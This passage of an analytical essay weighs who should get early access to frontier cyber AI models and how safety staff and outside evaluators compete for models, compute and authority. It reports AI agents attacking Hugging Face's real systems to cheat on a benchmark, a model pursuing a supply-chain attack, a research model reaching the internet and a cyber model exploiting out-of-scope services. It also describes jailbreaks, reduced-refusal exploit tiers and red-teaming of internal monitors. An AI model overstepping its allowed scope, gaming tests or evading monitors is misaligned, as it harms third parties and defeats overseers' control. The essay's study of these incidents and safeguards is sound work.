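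Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. That is close to the result of assuming that all of the about 200 partners found as many flaws on average as the 33 that answered. Partners that found few flaws may have been less likely to answer, so the multiplier could be too high.

OpenAI pays for similar work with the security company Trail of Bits in the project Patch the Planet. The project's dashboard showed 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects on 25 October, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas* (2026). The team had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466.

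| Programme and date | Flaws | Fixes | Fixes per 100 flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, serious open-source flaws, 22 May | 530 reported | 75 patched | 14 | Anthropic |
| Glasswing, all open-source flaws, 22 May | 1,596 reported | 97 patched | 6 | Openwall |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic, 6 October | About 134,500 found | Over 9,300 patches released | 7 | Punto Informatico |
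| Patch the Planet, 25 October | 1,995 findings | 466 patches accepted | 23 | Exame |

The rows are not a ranking of the programmes. Patch the Planet supplies engineers who write the patches, and counts findings that may turn out to be minor. One released patch may also fix several flaws. Every figure comes from an organisation with a stake in the result, and none measures whether users installed the patches.

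Faster patching can introduce new faults. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that maintainers had merged and found 21 regressions, in which a change broke something that had worked before. Sixteen affected how the software functioned, one slowed it down and four interfered with building or testing it. None weakened a security protection, though Trail of Bits was reviewing its own work.

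Companies fix their own code much faster than volunteers fix shared code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a publicly available model rather than the strongest one, patched more than 2,100 flaws. They did not have to wait for a volunteer to answer a report.

### How soon attackers catch up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That would give the first partners a head start of eight to 14 months from the April launch. This is Anthropic's own forecast, and its programme looks more valuable if the danger is close.

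OpenAI's GPT-5.5 narrowed the gap much sooner. OpenAI released it to ordinary customers about two weeks after Glasswing began, and it could complete a simulated attack on a company network. The UK institute found a jailbreak, and if OpenAI's fix had failed, skilled attackers could have had this ability within weeks. Mythos Preview, however, was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

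Defenders may fall behind even with a head start. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. The three security organisations expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. This is expert opinion, but it fits what the maintainers told Anthropic.

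### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and expanded it on 14 April, a week after Glasswing launched. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using objective criteria and automated identity checks where possible.

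Individuals could apply to OpenAI's cyber defence programme by verifying their identity on a website, while companies applied on behalf of a team (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Approved users got existing models with fewer refusals. Those who gave further proof that they were defenders could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse software without its source code. OpenAI first gave this version to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

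By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in a common web-programming tool. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote one for a demonstration server but would not use it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber also wrote a program to use the exploit against a live system. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

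Anthropic chose recipients based on which systems most needed protection, while OpenAI chose people who could prove their identity. Researchers unknown to large companies can qualify under OpenAI's method. But an identity check does not show whether someone's work protects anybody, and each additional account gives attackers another chance to obtain access.

The more accounts a programme approves, the greater the risk that at least one falls into the wrong hands. If each account had a 1 in 10,000 chance of this happening in a year, independently of the others, the risk would be about 0.5 per cent with 50 accounts and about 39 per cent with 5,000. A partner company may have hundreds of users, so a programme with 50 partners could have thousands. OpenAI responded to this danger by monitoring use and requiring stronger account security, including physical security keys for individuals from September.

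OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, lists both "democratizing cyber defense" and "preserving visibility and control" among its aims. The two can conflict. For instance, OpenAI may limit access to its most permissive models for customers who do not let it keep their data, because without that data it has few ways to detect misuse.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

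In August OpenAI reorganised defenders' access to its models under the name Daybreak. The Blue tier gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally block cyber requests. The Red tier gives them models specially trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95 per cent of advanced requests in an internal test, such as getting round a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5 per cent of these requests for ordinary customers and 2 per cent for Blue customers. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused nearly all of them.

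Some security researchers complain that these limits put Blue customers at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). The complaint is strong for people who simulate attacks for a living but weaker for teams that mainly review code and investigate alerts, since the test covered only the most advanced requests.

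OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and described it in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as more capable and more likely to stay within the scope researchers set. The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. It also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model wrote working exploits for 166 with the same testing system.

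The kernel project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. A well-funded criminal group could afford that if it had the model.

Reports differ on how many of these flaws now have patches. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all the flaws in OpenAI's preview. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and that other fixes were still in progress. The second account is more believable because it distinguishes proposed patches from finished ones and matches the slow pace of earlier open-source work.

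OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable cyber model, only to selected Red customers. It was therefore choosing centrally who got access, an approach it had rejected in April. Anthropic has moved the other way and now accepts applications from individual researchers to its Defense Access tier. Both companies now offer broad access to limited tools and narrow access to powerful ones, which is sensible if people between these two groups can get more powerful tools when their work requires them.

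### Who was left out

The first 50 or so Glasswing partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026), and lobbying favours organisations that can spare staff for it.

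Anthropic's estimate that an attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people also helps explain which defenders received Mythos first. No town's water company serves that many people, but a company that makes control software for thousands of water companies might, and a single patch from it could protect them all. Starting with such suppliers is reasonable as long as the water companies install the patches, though a small utility with one engineer may need help installing them more than it needs access to Mythos.

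A small organisation may be unable to afford access even after it is approved. At the launch prices, a scan that read 400 million tokens and wrote 40 million would cost $15,000. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Exame reports that the offer lasts six months and provides access rather than cash. A utility could still have a long list of flaws to fix when the subsidised help ends.

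Small firms can also benefit from these models through products they already buy. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI described giving its models to security vendors, who build them into their products and services. Small firms then do not need to apply for access, but they depend on what their vendors choose to offer and charge.

Open-source maintainers received access, credits and some money. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a person still has to check it. Anthropic was scanning more than 1,000 projects, and the $4 million in cash it gave in April would pay for about 27 people for a year, assuming each costs $150,000. More money for maintainers' time would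 probably have got more flaws patched than the same amount in credits.

Data retention rules also exclude some organisations. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A hospital or ministry may be legally barred from agreeing to this. Anthropic has promised a version that keeps the data in storage the customer controls. Until then, it exempts organisations it had already approved to use its newest models without retention.

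Defenders outside the United States gained access gradually. OpenAI has given access to NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The Polish team used the models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four have been published.

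Foreign defenders can also lose access because of US government decisions. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 because of the US export controls, then restored it for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). A power company abroad that had planned its repairs around the model would have had to stop partway through them.

### The government's part in choosing partners

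Under the US executive order of June 2026, federal agencies help choose the trusted partners that receive a covered frontier model before its wider release. President Trump signed the order hours after Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing, so during Glasswing's first two months the company had chosen partners without such a rule. By October, Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing each applicant for Specialized Access.

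There are good reasons to involve officials. Intelligence agencies know which systems foreign attackers are trying to enter, and regulators know which small utility supplies a military base or a major hospital. They can check an applicant's ownership and security record better than an AI company can, and they have no commercial reason to prefer a large customer.

An administration could let its other preferences affect who gets early access, rewarding companies that support it or leaving out critics and foreign competitors. An excluded company would have little chance of proving why it was left out. Transformer's account of why the testing centre's director lost his job in April gives this concern some support. The White House's request to keep new models from the UK institute also showed that its influence over access can slow an ally's safety testing.

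Letting developers choose which defenders get early access would not remove favouritism. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first Glasswing partners, and all three sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of work. Officials could brief this body on threats, and it could publish its criteria, explain refusals and hear appeals. Appeals would have to be quick, since one that took six months could use up most of the defenders' head start.

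### Whether testing came before access

Several Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks when Anthropic announced the programme. Anthropic also published its test results in a 244-page system card, its first for a model that was not on sale (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). The public, and outside evaluators who relied on public documents, therefore saw the results after some defenders had started work. In May Anthropic acknowledged that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It was relying on its choice of partners to prevent that misuse.

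OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking ability before the launch in August and rated it High but not Critical. A group of trusted customers already had the model by then, and OpenAI promised to publish a system card with further evaluations later. Those customers received the model after no more than a first round of tests, and perhaps during it.

In November, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-6 Cyber. In tests that lacked a standing instruction from OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited services outside its authorised scope 5.51 per cent of the time, or in about one test in 18. Defenders had by then been able to use it for almost three months. The tests may be harder than ordinary work, so customers may have seen a much lower rate, but even rare lapses matter in a tool that works inside a customer's network.

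GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope in 99.93 per cent of the same tests, failing about one in 1,400. Its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so the improvement may be smaller in situations unlike the training. OpenAI published a system card at the model's launch, so customers who joined then could read the results before joining.

Defenders have sometimes acted as extra testers. Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, tried OpenAI's Red models in a mock power plant, which an ordinary evaluator would rarely have. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the relays that protect electrical equipment, and OpenAI refined its safeguards after the tests.

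Most customer feedback is about refusals. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too often, though it complied with 57.3 per cent of the advanced requests. OpenAI trained the model's successor to comply more. Customers notice immediately when a model refuses a legitimate request, but they have less time and less reason to check whether it would deceive them or help a criminal. Defenders can add to safety testing in their own field, but a developer that relies on them instead of independent evaluators will hear much more about refusals than about dangers.

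### A similar programme in biology

Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its program for cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards for vetted people when restrictions on cybersecurity and biology would otherwise get in the way of their work (Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). A biologist who studies dangerous viruses can face the same refusals as a security researcher who studies malware.

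A head start probably helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. If a model gave vaccine researchers a year's lead, much of that year could pass before anyone was better protected. Early access could still help with quicker measures, such as detecting an outbreak or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but the patch counts from Glasswing don't show how much.

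### How well the programmes meet the conditions for priority

The conditions for putting essential workers first fit some of these defenders very well. A company that maintains an operating system reduces the harm that the model could cause, and often nobody else can change that system's code. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox show that the model can help substantially with such work in a short time. An overloaded open-source project does equally important work, but until it has more people to write patches, a stronger model mostly adds to its list of unfixed bugs.

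Many other organisations can improve their defences without early access to a model. Anthropic advises network defenders to install patches sooner, require a second proof of identity at login and keep full activity logs. It also notes that publicly available models already find many security flaws. A company that has not yet taken these steps has a weak claim to a model with fewer safeguards than other users get.

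One defender's use of a model does not stop another from using it, so a limited share of the supply means something different for model access than for ventilators. The limit has to be based on the risk of misuse, which grows with each new user, and on the hours needed to test each special version. GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber appeared within seven months. If one team of outside evaluators had spent 20 business days on each, the four would have taken it about a third of a year.

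The programmes do worst on the rule that people who benefit should not make the final decision. The tiers Anthropic published in October describe tasks instead of ranks, which is a clear improvement on a list of invited partners. But Anthropic and OpenAI still decide who qualifies, and they earn money from those they admit.

These cases do not show that evaluators should test defenders' models first. Before giving such a model a bonus, an evaluator could ask the developer what share of the serious flaws found in its previous programme now have patches, and how many users have installed them. A developer that could give only the share patched, such as Glasswing's 75 out of 530 in May, would deserve a small bonus. A developer that had also paid for maintainers to work through the backlog could reasonably ask for a larger one.

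## Cases in which safety staff had first call on models and resources

Outside defenders usually receive a model around the time its developer announces it. The developer's own safety staff need it much earlier, when their colleagues also want it, either to turn into a product or to help build the next model.

Safety staff want early versions of a model so that they can prepare their tests before the final version arrives. They need computing power to run it many times, and engineers to build secure places to run it. They also want the authority to delay a release or stop a training run, because otherwise the company can ignore what they find. Having that authority takes no resources, but using it can delay the work of many other teams.

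### How priority can enlarge testing capacity

Engineers who join a safety team can make every later test quicker. Suppose a team has 1,000 engineer-days a year and each test takes 50, so it completes 20 tests. If it first spends 100 days on software that cuts each test to 30 days, it can complete 30. If the company lends it engineers for those 100 days, it can complete 33. The software saves 20 days per test, so building it saves time overall only if the team runs more than five tests.

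Early access to a model can have a similar effect. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the systems that contain its research models. An older model might miss a weakness that the newest one could use. The UK AI Security Institute says its engineers have used frontier models to look for configuration errors in their own research platform.

Extra resources do little for a team that is short of something else. A team with thousands of unread test records, for example, needs people to read them before it needs more computing power.

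### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety staff in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of making superintelligent AI act as people intend. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to the team, as Shapira noted in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

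About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that amount and instead drew on an ordinary computing budget that the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run models, according to reports cited by Quartz. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have resented losing a dispute over resources, but everyone Fortune spoke to agreed that the team received far less than that amount.

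The promise was also vague. One source told Fortune that the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, the team would have received 80 units over four years under the first reading and 20 under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have given the team 1 unit in the first year without breaking its promise.

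A share fixed in this way also shrinks as the company's computing supply grows. If OpenAI's supply had doubled every year, 20 units would have fallen from 20 per cent of the total to 2.5 per cent after three years. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the 20 per cent as a commitment to AI safety, without limiting it to the Superalignment team. On that reading, computing power for other safety teams would count too, and outsiders could not tell from one team's budget whether the company had met the commitment.

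The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led it with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities.

Outsiders could check a company's promise of a share of its computing power if the promise stated the total from which the share is calculated, the period it covers and who does the counting. Even then, a yearly share does not suit every kind of safety work. Long research projects need a steady supply, but a team testing a model before launch needs a lot of computing power one week and perhaps little the next. A rule that urgent safety tests run first, up to a published limit, would suit that team better.

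Recent commitments are no easier to check. In August 2026 OpenAI announced more computing power for understanding how its systems reason and act, but the Free Press Journal's report on the announcement gives no amount or share. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year for each company, but it doesn't guarantee computing power or engineers for any particular safety team.

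### Testing before staff use a model

Even a well-equipped safety team can start testing too late. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that testing before public release suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but that a powerful AI model can do harm while only its developer has it. A thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or an AI agent with goals its developer did not intend could sabotage the company's research. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

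Stopping staff from using a dangerous model does not prevent its theft, because the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the developer keeps them. METR wants developers to secure their weights before they build more powerful models, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. It compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strong security long before anyone has a product.

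METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued more strongly for earlier testing in July 2026, writing that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted by Axios. His argument is persuasive about harm from misaligned agents, which can act as soon as someone runs them, but less persuasive about harm from criminals, who usually cannot use a model until its developer sells access or publishes the weights.

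Staff often use models long before the public hears of them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, so internal use must have begun by 24 February. An outside test in the week before the announcement would have followed at least five weeks of internal use.

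The formula for expected harm averted can show how much less harm a test averts after such a delay. In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 10 per cent chance of a problem that would do 100 units of harm, 30 of them during internal use. A test has a 50 per cent chance of finding the problem, and there is an 80 per cent chance that someone acts on the finding. A test that finishes before internal use averts 4.0 units of expected harm, while one that finishes just before release averts 2.8.

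However, the early test may have to use an unfinished version of the model. If that reduces its chance of finding the problem to 35 per cent, it too averts only 2.8 units. A developer could run quick tests before internal use and deeper ones on the final version, but this takes more expert time. If staff used four versions before release and outside evaluators spent five days on each, they would spend as long as on one 20-day evaluation. Developers' staff will probably have to do most of the early testing, with outsiders checking their methods and a sample of their results.

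Official guidance has begun to cover this period. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which the UK's AISI published on 12 October 2026, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It says rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers, but hopes that best practice it develops with them could later inform formal standards.

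Four days later, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in training and evaluation. The practices treat an evaluation as an activity that can itself cause harm. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise companies to carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to start or resume the work only when their leaders are satisfied with the result.

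OpenAI requires a safety review before employees use a model for practical work, which is the clearest current example of a check before internal use. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and keeps the model off the live internet. Once employees start using the model, it may have access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well and on controls around it. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer safety requirements slow down releases.

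### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber skills when AI agents in the test attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the cybersecurity benchmark, Tom's Guide reports.

The attack showed that giving testers early access to a model is risky. Testers may weaken a model's safeguards, give it hacking tools and tell it to attack something, which can make a test more dangerous than ordinary use. In some Anthropic tests, Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems.

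The AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real people. One of the models involved, Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. Independent testers therefore need safeguards as strong as a developer's.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. It also stopped research-cluster workloads that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before allowing it to resume. These changes required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security.

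OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first, partly because it wanted more evidence of alignment and working safeguards before starting its largest training run. Restarting product work first would have delayed the tests on which that run depended.

Monitoring also used computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20 per cent to the compute used to run the monitored models. If the total supply is fixed, the models can do about 17 per cent less work (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17). The monitoring estimate is unrelated to the 20 per cent in the Superalignment promise, but the company can measure it more easily because monitoring software runs alongside known tasks.

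The new rules also gave working staff some authority to stop a model. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a model has likely violated a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not have to prove that something is wrong, which matters when a model may have concealed what it was doing.

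On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology report. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" system that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Checking an alert is allowed to take half an hour, so a faster human decision would now help more than a faster way to stop the model.

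Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in August 2026 and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. For comparison, the UK institute lists just over 100 technical staff. Not all the engineers' work would be safety testing, but the move shows how many people a large developer can reassign to a problem it considers urgent. However, the halted evaluations could produce no findings while the engineers made repairs.

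The UK institute faced the same trade-off with fewer people. Several of its teams worked on security, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, before it resumed most evaluations. The repairs took time the institute could have spent on models, but made later tests safer. Better containment has limits, however. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

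### Access for outside safety researchers

A developer can supplement its safety staff by giving outside researchers free access to its models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it model access and tokens.

METR has shifted its attention from individual releases towards what happens inside companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on model evaluations in 2025 but only two in 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR had also published six reviews or stress tests of companies' internal safety work in 2026 by early November, compared with two in 2025. These lists may omit some of its smaller studies, but the change fits METR's argument that harm can occur before release.

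One of the six reports came from a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR spent about as long testing GPT-5, but a repair to the monitoring system can make every later model safer to use. Time spent attacking the system leaves METR less time to examine the next release.

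Outside researchers can also create a security risk. METR reported two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The theft could have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model with weakened safeguards. Developers should therefore check researchers' security as well as their skill before granting early access.

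### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They may watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, instead of testing only what the company sends them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge.

METR proposes three questions for evaluators to investigate. The first is what a company's internal incidents reveal about its models' alignment, and whether training may have hidden evidence of worse problems. The second is whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third is how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable models. To answer these questions well, evaluators would need internal records and conversations with staff. They would learn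 little from a week of sending prompts to a finished model.

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

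Anthropic says evaluators must be experts and must not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a difficult case under that standard because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture is a large firm and may be able to lose one client more easily than a small evaluator could, but the staff who run the joint business still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

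Non-profit evaluators have less to gain from a favourable verdict, but they need funding. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which lets it refuse payment from developers, though it still needs their permission to see unreleased models. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the sector needs "a viable business model".

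OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November for a first phase of embedded assessments. Its four partners are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the partners credible but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

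Embedding evaluators in AI companies leaves fewer of them available for other work. If METR kept three people inside each of the five companies with which it has piloted assessments, those 15 people would have little time to test a model from a sixth company, which might be smaller and have a weaker safety team. Evaluators could limit the problem by staying for a fixed period, giving the developer a list of fixes to make, and returning later to check them.

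### Who is indispensable, and who decides

Safety staff often meet the conditions for justified priority more easily than an outside company does. Their work is meant to reduce the same harm that the model may cause, and early access can change what they do within days. The harder condition is that nobody else could take over in time. An engineer meets it when the software that monitors internal agents fails and only that engineer can repair it. A famous researcher on a four-year project may deserve a steady supply of computing power, but can usually wait a day while the engineer uses it.

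In 2024, OpenAI quickly lost safety staff who were hard to replace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said resignations had decimated its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2024). Besides Leike and Sutskever, the article lists eight people who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Developers and governments were recruiting from the same small group of experts. Collin Burns, one of the eight, later worked at Anthropic and briefly led the American testing centre.

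When only a few people can do the work, the company has reason to give them priority until others can do it too, and to train those others. Suppose two engineers can run a monitoring system and each is independently absent on a tenth of working days. Both would be away on about 2.5 days in a 250-day working year. Training a third engineer would reduce the time with nobody available to a quarter of a day.

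Resignations are less predictable than holidays, because one dispute can make several colleagues leave together. A third engineer on the same team may leave with the other two, so at least one replacement should come from another team. The engineers should also write down how the system works. Training takes time from the people who can least spare it, so the company could lend them another engineer for three months, provided that engineer can run the system alone by the end.

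When computing power is short, the company needs a limit on the priority group's share and someone to settle disputes. More trained staff would not solve the shortage, since they would need computing power too. If the head of product settles disputes, safety staff may lose whenever a launch is close, while a head of safety could treat almost any experiment as urgent. A manager with no project in the queue could instead apply a published rule, and staff could appeal to someone who can delay a release.

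The most serious appeals at OpenAI might go to an existing board committee, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which is the non-profit that oversees the company. The committee can supervise decisions about moving a model from one stage to the next. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, describes it as supposedly able to halt a release. Its members do not compete with staff for computing power. They are too remote from daily work to decide which team gets an engineer, but they could review how often the company had refused safety staff's requests and what happened afterwards.

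Priority should not exempt safety staff from the company's safety and security rules. Red-teamers may need the most capable model first, without its usual refusals, so they should work in the most secure environment, with logs that somebody outside the team reads. Researchers who build the monitoring system should not be the only people who can switch it off.

Confidentiality rules also apply to safety staff, but a company can use them to discourage criticism. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot judge who is right from these statements. A written agreement between the developer, its staff and its evaluators could set out what staff may share and let an employee who is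 unsure ask someone outside the chain of command.

A safety team that receives a model first should still pass a risk review before it begins dangerous tests, even if the launch is a week away. If the review leaves too little time for the tests, the company can delay the launch.
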